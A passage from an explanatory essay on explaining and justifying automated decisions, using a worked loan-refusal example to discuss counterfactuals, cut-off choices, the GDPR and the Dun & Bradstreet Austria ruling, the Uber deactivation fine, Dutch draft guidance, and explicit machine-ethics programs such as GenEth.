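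Limiting explanations to helpful advice can also hide discrimination. In the law school experiment, once the researchers allowed only valid values for race, the program always changed Black students' race to white and never changed white students' race. This was strong evidence that the network treated Black students worse. A developer who wanted to give practical advice would prevent the program from changing race, since students can't change theirs, and the evidence would disappear. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

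Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, point out that the opposite mistake is also possible. A model may disadvantage a group by using postcodes, without using race at all. It may also use race to make its predictions fairer, and then a counterfactual that mentions race will look more damning than it should.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which would help Ana. Some companies go further and let customers try out changes in an online simulator. The usual objection is that people could use the simulator to work out the model. If it displayed scores, Ana could recover her lender's entire rule with four queries, one for her own file and one for each input. Companies that regard their models as trade secrets won't like this, but it is hard to see how it would harm anyone if borrowers knew a rule as simple as hers.

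Barocas and colleagues think lenders should at least disclose how they generate their explanations. It would also make sense to require lenders to state the effect of every entry that the applicant could show to be false, even if correcting that entry alone would not change the result. "Without the missed payment you would have scored 49" is about the most useful sentence the lender could write to Ana, but a program that searches only for approvals will never produce it.

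### The judgement in the cut-off

None of the explanations so far gives a reason for the pass mark of 50. If the lender lowered it to 45, the attributions in the table would stay the same. The counterfactuals would change, since €2,500 a month would then be enough, but Ana would still have no reason for either pass mark.

One way to set a pass mark is to ask which loans make money. Say the lender gains g when a borrower repays and loses L when a borrower defaults. If the risk of default is p, it can expect to make (1 − p) × g − p × L on the loan. This is positive when:

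p < g / (g + L)

If a good loan earns the lender €200 and a bad one loses €1,800, the limit on default risk is 200/2,000, or 10%. At that risk, the lender earns €1,800 on nine good loans and loses that amount on the tenth.

When this lender refuses someone who would have repaid, it counts only the €200 it fails to earn. But the applicant may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate or go without what she needed the money for. If the lender counts that harm as another €200, approving a borrower who repays is worth €400 in total, and the limit rises to 400/2,200, or about 18%.

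Suppose that 50 points correspond to a 10% risk and 45 points to an 18% risk. Ana's current file fails both standards. Once the lender deletes the false entry, she has 49 points. She then fails if the lender counts only its own money, which puts the cutoff at 50, but passes if it also counts the harm to applicants it wrongly refuses, which puts the cutoff at 45. The data and the prediction about her are the same in both cases.

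It isn't obvious which standard is right. If risk rises evenly between the two scores, Ana's risk is a little under 12% with her file corrected. The lender would then expect to lose about €33 by lending to her, while the expected harm to her from a refusal would be about €177. That looks like a good reason to lend, but at the 18% limit the lender would expect to lose about €164 on each loan, and other borrowers might pay for it through higher interest.

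Concern for applicants isn't always a reason to lend, either. People who default may end up with debts they can't pay and a worse credit record. If the lender counted €1,800 of harm to each borrower who defaulted, on top of its own loss, the limit would be 400/4,000, or 10% again. Two lenders could therefore both require 50 points, one to protect its profits and the other out of concern for applicants. Ana couldn't use her score, her attributions or any number of counterfactuals to work out which reason her lender had.

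Other systems contain similar hidden judgements. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted chemotherapy treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Some treatments may give patients more time and others more comfort, so any ranking of them involves a view about how to weigh a longer life against comfort. A patient might well accept the medical facts and still disagree with the ranking.

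### Explaining what people decided

Someone at the lender chose the pass mark, so a person has to give the reason for it. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about machine learning in general. Developers decide how to balance different kinds of error. For example, the makers of a self-driving car may accept many false alarms about pedestrians to miss fewer real pedestrians. Explanation methods can help show the consequences of such a choice, but they can't justify it.

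In their medical example, they trained two neural networks to predict whether an intensive care patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The networks were right about 86.5% and 87.1% of the time, a difference of one or two of the 231 patient admissions in the test. The networks differed more in their attributions. One gave almost no importance to age or gender and relied more on things a clinician would normally consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. The other gave age and gender more importance.

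A regulator can use this to decide what to ask about, but it doesn't settle which network a hospital should use. Somebody still has to choose one and defend the choice, and McDermid and colleagues warn against assuming that the network that ignores gender is less biased.

Loi and colleagues suggest disclosing the goal of the system, how its designers made that goal measurable, and the tests that show how well the system meets it. They call this "design publicity". Ana's lender would say that its goal is profitable lending, and that it translates this into a 10% limit on risk by counting a gain of €200, a loss of €1,800 and nothing for the harm of a wrongful refusal. It would also publish how often people with about 50 points default, and admit that it doesn't know how many of the people it refuses would have repaid.

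The zero for wrongful refusals is probably the most revealing item in this account, and no analysis of Ana's file would uncover it. The lender would also have to explain its choice of inputs, including why it counts time at an address, whether it considered asking why people had moved, and why it decided not to.

Loi and colleagues also argue that if a system pursues a justifiable goal well enough and its users apply it consistently, all the resulting decisions are justified, even those based on wrong predictions. This is reasonable when an applicant's file is correct, because no lender can predict perfectly. But it doesn't answer Ana's complaint, because the lender applied its rule to a file that wrongly recorded a missed payment.

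To justify a requirement, a lender has to state a norm and show that the requirement satisfies it. Saying "We require 50 points because that corresponds to a 10% risk" is not enough. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argue that explainability is not enough to make algorithmic decisions legitimate, and that the key requirements are that people can justify and contest them. They also built an interactive tool, Algocate. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes it as generating evidence for and against a decision, within a framework where people contest decisions by reference to norms.

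A stated norm gives Ana something to test. If the lender's norm is to approve every loan on which it expects to make money, she can ask whether it loses money on people with 49 points. If it does, she can still object that the norm ignores what refusals do to applicants. Without a stated norm, the lender can defend the pass mark as good for profits when she complains about fairness, and as protection for borrowers when she complains about profits.

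Scholars differ on how much of the explanation a justification could replace. The ethicists Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that people can contest and plan around decisions better if they understand why the decisions are correct than if they can inspect the algorithm. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) claim only that people who want to contest a decision need to know both its rationale and how the system works.

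The modest claim is easier to accept. An honest justification for refusing Ana would have to mention the missed payment, because the refusal is correct by the lender's norm only if the file is correct. So the justification would contain much of the explanation.

Asking for justifications also carries a risk. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) defines them as reasons that aim to make a decision acceptable, and a persuasive letter might make a bad decision acceptable to the person who receives it. This is a good reason to insist on a norm and evidence that an outsider can check.

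### Fitting it into a letter

The explanation now includes Ana's data, the rule, a table of contributions, several counterfactuals, the reasoning behind the pass mark, and test results. Hardly anyone who has just been refused a loan wants to read all that. Barocas and colleagues accept that a complete model would overwhelm many people, and US lenders in practice give no more than four reasons. But whoever shortens the explanation decides what the applicant learns, which was also the problem with choosing a single counterfactual.

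The best reply is to provide the explanation in layers. Ana gets a short letter, with more detail available to her and to anyone who helps her. The letter might read as follows:

> We refused your application because it scored 39 points and we require 50. We set this limit so that we lend only when we expect to make money. We counted an income of €2,200 a month, one year at your address and one missed payment, which a credit agency reported to us. Without the missed payment you would have scored 49. To reach 50, you would then have needed €50 more income a month or about two and a half more months at your address. If any of this is wrong, or if we should know something else, you can write to our review team.

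The next layer would contain the rule, the table and further counterfactuals, including a warning that she would lose points by moving house. The layer below that would contain the record of design choices and tests, for regulators, lawyers and researchers. Tajouri and colleagues similarly distinguish popularised explanations for lay people from expert ones for specialists. The lawyers' version may need some care, since Mansi and colleagues cite studies showing that judges do not find counterfactual explanations intuitive.

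A lender could abuse layers by putting everything awkward in the bottom one. A sensible rule is that the letter must contain whatever only the applicant can check. An auditor can check the arithmetic and a regulator can question the pass mark, but only Ana is likely to know that she never missed a payment. The letter should also explain the limit's purpose in a sentence, as this one does, or most applicants will not realise that somebody chose it.

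Simplifying the explanation also must not make the system look better than it is. McDermid and colleagues warn that people will trust a system too much if its explanations seem more rigorous and complete than they are. If the lender's figures were estimates from a machine-learned model, the lender would have to say so in the letter, even if that added a sentence.

Dividing an explanation into layers doesn't reduce the work of writing it in full. Ana may never open the lower layers, but a debt adviser who has seen forty refusals like hers might.

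## What does the law already require?

Few lenders would choose to send Ana a letter like that, but in the European Union they already have to tell her much of what it contains. This duty comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 to almost any organisation that handles personal data.

Article 22 of the GDPR bars organisations from using a computer alone to make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 lets people see the data an organisation holds about them and, at least for fully automated decisions, get "meaningful information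 about the logic involved".

Neither article uses the word "explanation", which appears only in the GDPR's non-binding preamble. Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract that cost €10 a month, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it does.

### CK's phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria turned down a woman, whom the judges call CK, because an automated check by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough to pay €10. She went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her about the logic of the assessment. The company had told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it went to court arguing that the rest was a trade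 secret.

In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled in CK's favour. She asked the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, to make Dun & Bradstreet comply. The city refused, saying the company had already told her enough, although the company had added nothing since the ruling.

CK sued again. The Vienna administrative court noticed that the company seemed to have given her untrue information. The score the company had disclosed showed very good credit, but the operator had refused her because the assessment found the opposite.

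The Vienna court didn't know what exactly to order the company to hand over, so it appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company had given CK for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the company to add a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's score, so that she could check all this.

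With such a list, Ana would receive her three entries, the lender's formula and the points for each entry. The intervals don't matter in her case, because every year at an address counts separately. But if the lender gave the same points to everyone who had moved within the last three years, she would need to know that, or she might wait a year to reapply and gain nothing. She could use the other scores to check that applicants with the same figures also got 39.

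### What the Court decided

The Vienna court asked the EU judges how much of this the GDPR guarantees. They answered that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" when the company used her data to reach its result.

For that reason the Court of Justice of the European Union held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own. Both might be accurate, but most people could not work out from either why they had been refused. The Court added that a company can't escape the duty by pointing out how complicated its system is. People must still be able to understand which of their data the system used.

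The judges left the details to the Vienna court, but suggested it could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK to what extent different data about her would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the judges did not use that term.

On its own, the suggestion would let Ana's lender tell her about her income but not the missed payment. But the judgment also requires the lender to make clear which of her data it used, and the Court pointed out that Article 15 separately entitles people to see their data so that they can check it. Together, these two duties should reveal the false entry.

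The words "actually applied" matter just as much, because they amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness. Dun & Bradstreet therefore has to explain how it arrived at the assessment that lost CK her contract, and why that assessment differed from the good score it sent her.

CK has a right to a faithful explanation, but her means of checking that she has got one seem rather weak. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough to verify the explanation, and warned that otherwise a company could supply false information. The expert's list of other people's scores was one way to check, but the judges didn't adopt it. They also didn't say that she could have the formula as well as a plain explanation, and they quoted official guidelines that don't necessarily require a company to disclose the full algorithm.

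Judges and regulators do some of the checking instead. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access wherever it would compromise a business secret, but the Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. The Houston judge, by contrast, protected the vendor's secrets but not the school district's use of the scores. Under the European approach, the company can keep using the score, provided that an independent regulator or court has examined the secret.

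The Court also said that when a computer has decided alone, the main purpose of the explanation is to let people use their rights to give their view and to contest the decision. Someone who doesn't know the reasons can't do either effectively. This reasoning is close to Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy, and it lets judges test any letter of refusal by asking whether the recipient could use it to argue back.

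A letter that says only "your score was too low" fails that test. It is less clear whether the lender must also explain why it requires 50 points. Anyone contesting the pass mark needs that reason, but the Court described the right as a right to learn how the company used the person's data. That is mostly explanation in the sense used here, with little justification. A lawyer might argue that "principles" covers the reason for the pass mark, though the judgment gives no such example.

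### When has a computer decided alone?

All this applies only if the decision was automated, which gives companies a reason to say that a person was involved. The Court had already closed one loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculated scores and banks decided on the loans, so neither seemed to make an automated decision. According to a document of the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the outcome depends mainly on that score, even if a person at the bank makes the final decision.

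Drivers for ride-hailing apps have tested the point most thoroughly. Several sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters, after it deactivated their accounts and accused them of fraud. Uber said that its staff had investigated each case, and in 2021 a district court accepted this. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the decision in April 2023. It found that human involvement in the deactivations had been little more than symbolic, and that Uber owed the drivers an explanation.

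The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reached a similar view of Uber in August 2026 and fined it €824,990,000. Reuters reported that this would be the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR. The case began when a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French regulator on behalf of 171 drivers in France. The Dutch authority took over because of the location of Uber's headquarters.

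According to the Dutch authority, Uber's software monitored people's driving and passenger ratings between 2018 and 2022. It suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's statement on the case, adds that low ratings could lead to temporary or permanent deactivation, and that there was a "complete absence of human intervention". The effect was clearly significant, because a driver whose account is blocked can't earn anything through the app.

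The authority separately found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how it made these decisions. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, notes that the published summary doesn't divide the fine between this finding and the one about the lack of human involvement.

Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that drivers could dispute them. It also called the fine disproportionate because few people were affected, saying that in 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings.

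The factual dispute may be narrower than it sounds. Uber's denial, as Reuters reports it, concerns permanent deactivations. The company says the fraud suspensions were short, which doesn't answer the charge that software alone imposed them. A driver might reasonably consider a week's lost income significant even if the account comes back, and the authority agrees. The figure of 126 drivers covers only those deactivated over ratings in one year, so it leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud.

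The amount of the fine may not be final. Uber is still fighting two earlier fines from the same authority, and PPC Land cites an analysis that found companies had overturned or were challenging close to 40% of GDPR fines announced so far, by value. The authority says Uber has since stopped the practice, which probably matters more to drivers than the amount. The fine doesn't compensate them, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, says it is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

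Ana's lender would change nothing by adding a caseworker who always confirms the score. The Dutch authority argued in a draft on human intervention that a reviewer must have real power to overrule the computer and must use it when warranted.

Many organisations don't seem to know these rules. In October 2026 the authority published the results of an inquiry into 29 Dutch debt collection agencies, some of which use AI to estimate whether people will pay, drawing on sources such as social media. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) reports that some of the agencies' decisions were fully automated. According to ANP's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus*, the authority said only that there was a real chance that agencies were making fully automated decisions without knowing it. The industry's association replied that it couldn't yet judge whether the sample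 was typical of its members.

The people affected often don't know the rules either. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that the authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five didn't know they could ask for a human to be involved when an automated system made a decision about them.

### The Dutch draft guidance

The Court left others to work out what a good explanation looks like in practice. The most detailed attempt so far is a 31-page draft that the Dutch authority published in April 2026.

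The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidelines ask for two explanations. Everyone should get a general explanation of what kinds of data the organisation uses and how much weight they carry overall, usually before the decision, for instance when they fill in the application form. Anyone who asks should then get a personal one. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, this must cover the data that counted in the person's case, the essential elements of the algorithm (including the weights and any intermediate scores), and the connection between the data and the decision. The organisation normally has one month to reply.

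The authority also wants explanations in layers, much like Ana's letter. The first layer tells people what the decision is, which data mattered most and what rights they have, and they can click through to a fuller account. The authority would like organisations to state the algorithm's objective too. This goes a little further towards justification than the Court did, since Ana's lender would have to say that it aims to make only profitable loans.

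Some of the authority's advice is about wording. One of its bad examples tells an applicant that he was refused a loan because he scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The better version says that the amount he asked for had the greatest influence. The authority also warns against "may", "could" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court had found too vague in 2024. This is good advice when a lender knows what happened and is being evasive, but it is riskier when the explanation comes from a post hoc method, because the uncertainty is then real.

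To show why explanations matter, the authority cites a Finnish loan applicant whom a lender had automatically refused. He asked for an explanation and learnt that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish.

The hardest part of the draft concerns systems that nobody can explain well. The authority places models on a scale from easy to hard to explain. At the easy end is a formula for house prices such as price = 100,000 + 5,000 × floor area. It has few inputs, each extra square metre adds the same amount, and the price never falls as the area grows. Ana's score is also at this end. Large decision trees and some neural networks are harder to explain, but organisations can partly explain them with attributions or counterfactuals. The authority cites a study that found none of these techniques complete enough for people to check the decision, so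 organisations may have to supplement them.

Before using a model, an organisation has to establish whether it will be able to explain the results. The data protection authority thinks no adequate technique exists yet for explaining opaque models. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) concludes that organisations that let these models decide alone are unlikely to meet their duty under the GDPR.

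This looks stricter than the judgment it relies on. The Court suggested that counterfactuals might be enough, and a lender can produce those for any model. Lenders with opaque models will surely make this argument. The authority could reply that a few counterfactuals don't reveal the "procedure and principles actually applied", and that complexity is no excuse. Both positions have support in the judgment, and a court will probably have to choose between them.

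Under the draft, asking a language model to explain its own decision does not count as an explanation. In the authority's example, reported in an April article in PPC Land (2026), a model that has answered "3" when asked for the square root of 9 may add that 3 times 3 is 9. This shows that the answer is right, but not how the model arrived at it. The authority's reason is that a model can't examine its own parameters or training.

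The objection applies to a model that made the decision. If Ana's lender used a model only to put its arithmetic into friendly sentences, the explanation would still come from the rule, and someone could check the letter against that rule.

Under the draft, a lender may shorten an explanation to protect trade secrets or to prevent applicants from gaming the system, but it may never withhold the explanation. It must name a concrete interest, since a general worry about business is not enough. It must also explain as much as it can, and tell the applicant that it has left something out and why.

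None of this is binding. The consultation closed in May 2026, and the authority said it would publish the final version later that year, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the programme note for a workshop the authority held. The final version had apparently not been published by early October.

The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, instead of a right that individuals hold. The proposal would explicitly allow a company to automate a decision even if a human could have made it. The Dutch government has warned that parts of the package would undermine core principles of data protection.

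### Other rules in Europe, Britain and America

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a second right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. The person affected can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that aren't fully automated, so a lender couldn't avoid it by adding a caseworker. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

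Ana might not benefit from it. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and her lender's formula could well be that kind of software. Article 86 was also due to apply only from August 2026, and amendments that summer postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. HCC's *FRIA voor AI-systemen komt eraan*, an article by a Dutch computer users' association, gives December 2027 for one of them, the duty to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, and it is unclear whether a refused applicant could already rely on it.

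Britain started from the same GDPR but has loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally automate significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a person intervene on request. A refused applicant in London can therefore demand much the same as one in Vienna, but the lender no longer has to show that it needed to automate the decision or had consent to do so.

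In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders that refuse credit to give applicants the specific main reasons or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. Saying that an applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. These duties apply whether a person or a computer made the decision.

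The American rules may work better than the GDPR for someone with a false entry on file. The applicant is told the agency's name without having to know that she has a right to it, and nobody has to argue about how automated the decision was. The rules do less for someone whose data are correct. A lender doesn't have to say how much each reason counted or what would have changed the result, and the applicant has no general right to have a person reconsider her case.

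Some states are adding their own requirements. From January 2027, new rules in California require businesses that use automated technology in place of human judgement for significant decisions to give people notice and, on request, information about the system's logic and how it produced the outcome. But the state's privacy law exempts data covered by federal financial privacy rules, so the rules leave out much of ordinary lending. Colorado's law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, also takes effect in January 2027.

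### What Ana could demand

If Ana lives in the EU, the refusal falls squarely under the GDPR, because the lender's computer made it alone and credit is the standard example of a significant decision. From the lender she could demand:

- a copy of the data it holds about her, including the missed payment and whatever it knows about the source of that entry
- an explanation of how it used her income, her year at the address and the missed payment to reach its decision
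- correction of the false entry
- a person who will look at the refusal again
- a chance to tell that person why she moved and why she thinks the decision is wrong

If the lender based its refusal on a search of a credit database, EU consumer credit law also requires it to tell Ana the result and name the database, without her having to ask. That would probably be her quickest way to find the mistake.

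Her position would be weaker if a caseworker had really considered her application. She could still see her data and have them corrected, but the lender could argue that Article 22 did not apply and that she therefore had no right to the explanation the Court recognised. A new EU directive on consumer credit, which applies from 20 November 2026, largely fills this gap. When a lender uses automated processing to assess whether someone can repay, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view and request a review.

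Delay is a more serious problem. CK won her first court case in 2019, and more than five years later judges were still working out what the company owed her. The French regulator received the Uber drivers' complaint in 2020, and the fine came in 2026. Most lenders will presumably answer a simple request within the month, but if a lender resists, the applicant will need the money long before she gets the explanation.

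The lender must correct its record of the missed payment, which brings Ana to 49 points, and let her describe what happened at her old address. The GDPR does not require it to give her a point for that explanation.

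## Are the reasons a system gives its real ones?

EU law entitles Ana to learn how the lender actually used her data, but she would have trouble telling a true account from one that only sounds right. CK received a score that contradicted the decision against her, and it took a court to identify the contradiction.

People tend to judge an explanation by whether it fits the outcome and what they know about lending, but many explanations can fit a single refusal. Ana's lender could write that it refuses everyone who earns less than €2,500, everyone who moved less than two years ago, or everyone with a missed payment. Each explanation would match her file but be false, because the lender decides by adding up points.

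To expose a false account, someone has to change the file and check whether the decision changes as it would if the account were true. With an income of €2,750, Ana would get the loan despite her recent move and the missed payment, so the letters about those two things are wrong. Another applicant earns €2,400, has lived at one address for four years and has no missed payments. That applicant scores 68, so the letter about income is wrong too.

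Ana can't run these experiments, but the lender can. How much the lender needs them depends on whether its system follows rules that people can read, calculates a score in a way nobody can follow, or is a language model that produces reasons in words.

### Learning a rule from ethicists

Some researchers have built programs that make ethical choices using explicit rules. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that learns such rules from ethicists' judgements. In its main example, a car could take control from a driver who is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something.

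An ethicist scores both options, taking control and leaving the driver alone, on five duties: to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. A score is positive if the option satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The ethicist also enters which option is better, based on a consensus among ethicists. GenEth then subtracts the worse option's scores from the better option's scores.

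GenEth starts with a rule so loose that every option beats every other, and tightens it until it no longer lets the worse option beat the better one in any case. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The better option is to leave the driver alone, which scores 2 points more on autonomy than taking control. GenEth therefore requires the winning option to be at most 1 point worse on autonomy, which rules out taking control.

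In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of lane with nothing ahead. Taking control is better here, although it scores 2 points lower on autonomy, and under the rule so far, it would not be allowed. GenEth adds a second clause, under which an option is also preferred if it scores at least 1 point higher on staying in lane.

After six cases the principle had five clauses. One option is preferable to another if at least one of these is true, where "better" means by at least 1 point:

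- It keeps the car in lane better.
- It prevents collisions better.
- It prevents imminent harm to people better.
- It keeps to the speed limit better and is at most 1 point worse at preventing harm.
- It is at most 1 point worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm.

Two of the six cases involve speeding. One driver is far over the limit for no apparent reason, while the other is taking a passenger to hospital. In the table, taking control and leaving the driver alone score the same on collisions and staying in lane.

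| Duty | Speeding for no reason | Speeding to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Respect autonomy | −2 | −2 |
| Keep to the speed limit | +4 | +2 |
| Prevent imminent harm | 0 | −2 |

When the driver has no good reason to speed, the speed-limit clause supports taking control, which gains 4 points on keeping to the limit and loses none on preventing harm. When the driver is speeding to hospital, taking control loses 2 points on preventing harm, more than that clause allows, and no other clause supports it. The car leaves the driver alone because that prevents harm better.

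GenEth can report these comparisons, the clause that decided the matter, and the cases that clause came from. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018), an independent survey of such programs, describes GenEth's explanations in much the same way. The explanations are faithful because the program uses these same comparisons to make its choice, so nobody has to reconstruct its reasons afterwards.

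A reader can also use the clauses to find faults in the principle. Suppose a driver swerves out of lane to avoid a pedestrian. Steering back would return the car to its lane, so the lane clause supports taking control, regardless of what happens to the pedestrian. The harm clause supports leaving the driver in control. The principle therefore gives the car no reason to prefer the option that spares the pedestrian. Anderson and Anderson accept that six cases don't cover everything a driver might do and expect further cases to refine the principle.

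Five ethicists each answered 28 questions as a check on GenEth's principles. The questions covered four areas, including driving and reminding patients to take medication. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on each question. This is encouraging, but the test favored the program. About 60% of the questions came from cases it had learned from, and one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with every answer. Without that ethicist, agreement was 95 of 112, or about 85%.

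Agreement among a few ethicists is some evidence for a rule, though a driver might reasonably ask why their view should bind her. Anderson and Anderson limit the problem by saying that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree. That would exclude many decisions. The ethicists in their test disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment. They might well disagree about Ana's pass mark too, since a lender can defend both 45 and 50.

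### A robot and a refused medicine

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) applies the same approach to a robot that looks after an elderly person. A value-driven agent is a program that scores each available action on a set of duties, ranks the actions by a learned principle and takes the highest-ranked one.

In their worked example it is time for the patient's medication. The robot has reminded the patient, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. The robot has six possible actions, of which four satisfy at least one duty:

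| Action | Stay ready for use | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient that it will notify an overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer now | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Charge its battery | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Go and wait for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot warns the patient. Compared with charging, a warning is 2 points better at preventing harm and 1 point worse on both readiness and autonomy. The clause that decides this comparison requires an advantage of at least 1 point on harm and allows any loss of readiness or autonomy. Doing good doesn't affect the result, because both actions score −1 on it. A warning is also better than immediately notifying the overseer, because it prevents harm equally well and intrudes less on the patient's autonomy.

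The original robot made such choices but couldn't explain them, because the knowledge behind them was only implicit in the program. Liao and colleagues added a layer that turns each comparison into an argument for or against an action, using what is called an argumentation framework. They proved that an action is acceptable in this framework exactly when the robot could choose it. Explanations from a separate layer can easily fail to match the decisions they describe, but the proof rules that out here.

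The proof doesn't cover the scores in the table. These come from a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation) that the program learned from examples the project's ethicist supplied. Anyone who can read the table can ask about a score that looks odd, such as the point charging earns for readiness even though the battery is full.

A patient might ask the harder question of whether the deciding clause is justified. Under that clause, preventing a single point of harm outweighs any loss of autonomy, but many people believe that a competent adult may refuse medicine without a robot threatening to report the refusal. The explanation shows the patient which clause to object to, but it doesn't justify the clause.

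Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) encounter the same gap in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, where they imagine a hospital robot with a low battery. It can either resuscitate the patient in front of it or recharge so that it can probably save several others later. They think it should resuscitate the patient, and that explicit, ranked principles should guarantee this. But they assume that somebody has already chosen and justified those principles, and they claim only that "at least some ethicists" would agree about the robot.

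These programs have also been studied in simplified settings. According to Dennis and Fisher, the case studies either establish the facts in very simple ways or have someone supply them. Ana's lender also has a readable rule, but it applied that rule to a false record of a missed payment. A program that compared duties perfectly would make the same mistake if its file contained the same false record.

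### Explaining a model from outside

In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) argue for learning logical rules of this kind instead of opaque models, because people can inspect and adjust the rules. But lenders mostly have thousands of past loans to learn from, and models trained on them may combine hundreds of inputs. To explain such a model's results, a developer often builds a simpler model that imitates it and takes the reasons from the simpler model.

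Suppose a second lender uses a learned model that works like Ana's formula, with one difference. A missed payment lowers the score by 16 points for anyone who has lived at their address for less than two years and by 4 points for everyone else. The developer doesn't know this and fits a simple formula that subtracts 10 points from everyone's score for a missed payment, the same formula Ana's lender uses.

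By the formula Ana scores 39, while the model gives her 44 + 5 − 16 = 33. Both refuse her, so she counts as a success if the developer checks how often the two agree. Yet a letter based on the formula would mislead her in several ways:

| What the letter would tell Ana | Formula | Actual model |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost for the missed payment | 10 | 16 |
| Income needed, if nothing else changes | €2,750 | €3,050 |
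| Years at her address needed, if nothing else changes | 3.2 | 2 |

If she found a job nearby that paid €2,750, the model would give her 44 points and the lender would refuse her again, even though it had told her that this income was enough.

The formula gets even the decision wrong for other applicants. Someone who earns €2,100, has lived at one address for three years and has missed one payment scores 53 with the model and gets the loan. The formula scores the same person 47, which would mean a refusal, so an explanation based on it would give reasons for refusing a loan that the model approved.

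Two methods can also give different results when neither is wrong. Suppose the developer compares Ana with an applicant who earns €2,700, has lived at one address for four years and has no missed payments. One method starts with Ana's file and swaps in the other applicant's entries one at a time. Her score rises by 27 points for the address, 16 for the missed payment and 10 for income. Another method does the reverse, swapping Ana's entries into the other applicant's file. The score falls by 15 points for the address, 10 for income and only 4 for the missed payment.

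All six figures are true of the model. They differ because a missed payment matters more for someone who has just moved. But if the lender's letter has room for only two reasons, Ana will learn about the missed payment only if the lender uses the first method. If it uses the second, she might never discover the false entry.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concluded in 2019 that when the stakes are high, organisations should use models that people can read instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. A simpler model built to explain an opaque one must be wrong somewhere, she argued, because if it matched the original everywhere, it would be the original. She also disputed that readable models are generally less accurate. She thinks they often predict about as well when the data are orderly records with meaningful entries, such as income or past payments.

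She would clearly be right about the second lender. Its whole model is Ana's formula with two penalties for a missed payment instead of one. The lender could explain that to applicants in one sentence and discard the imitation.

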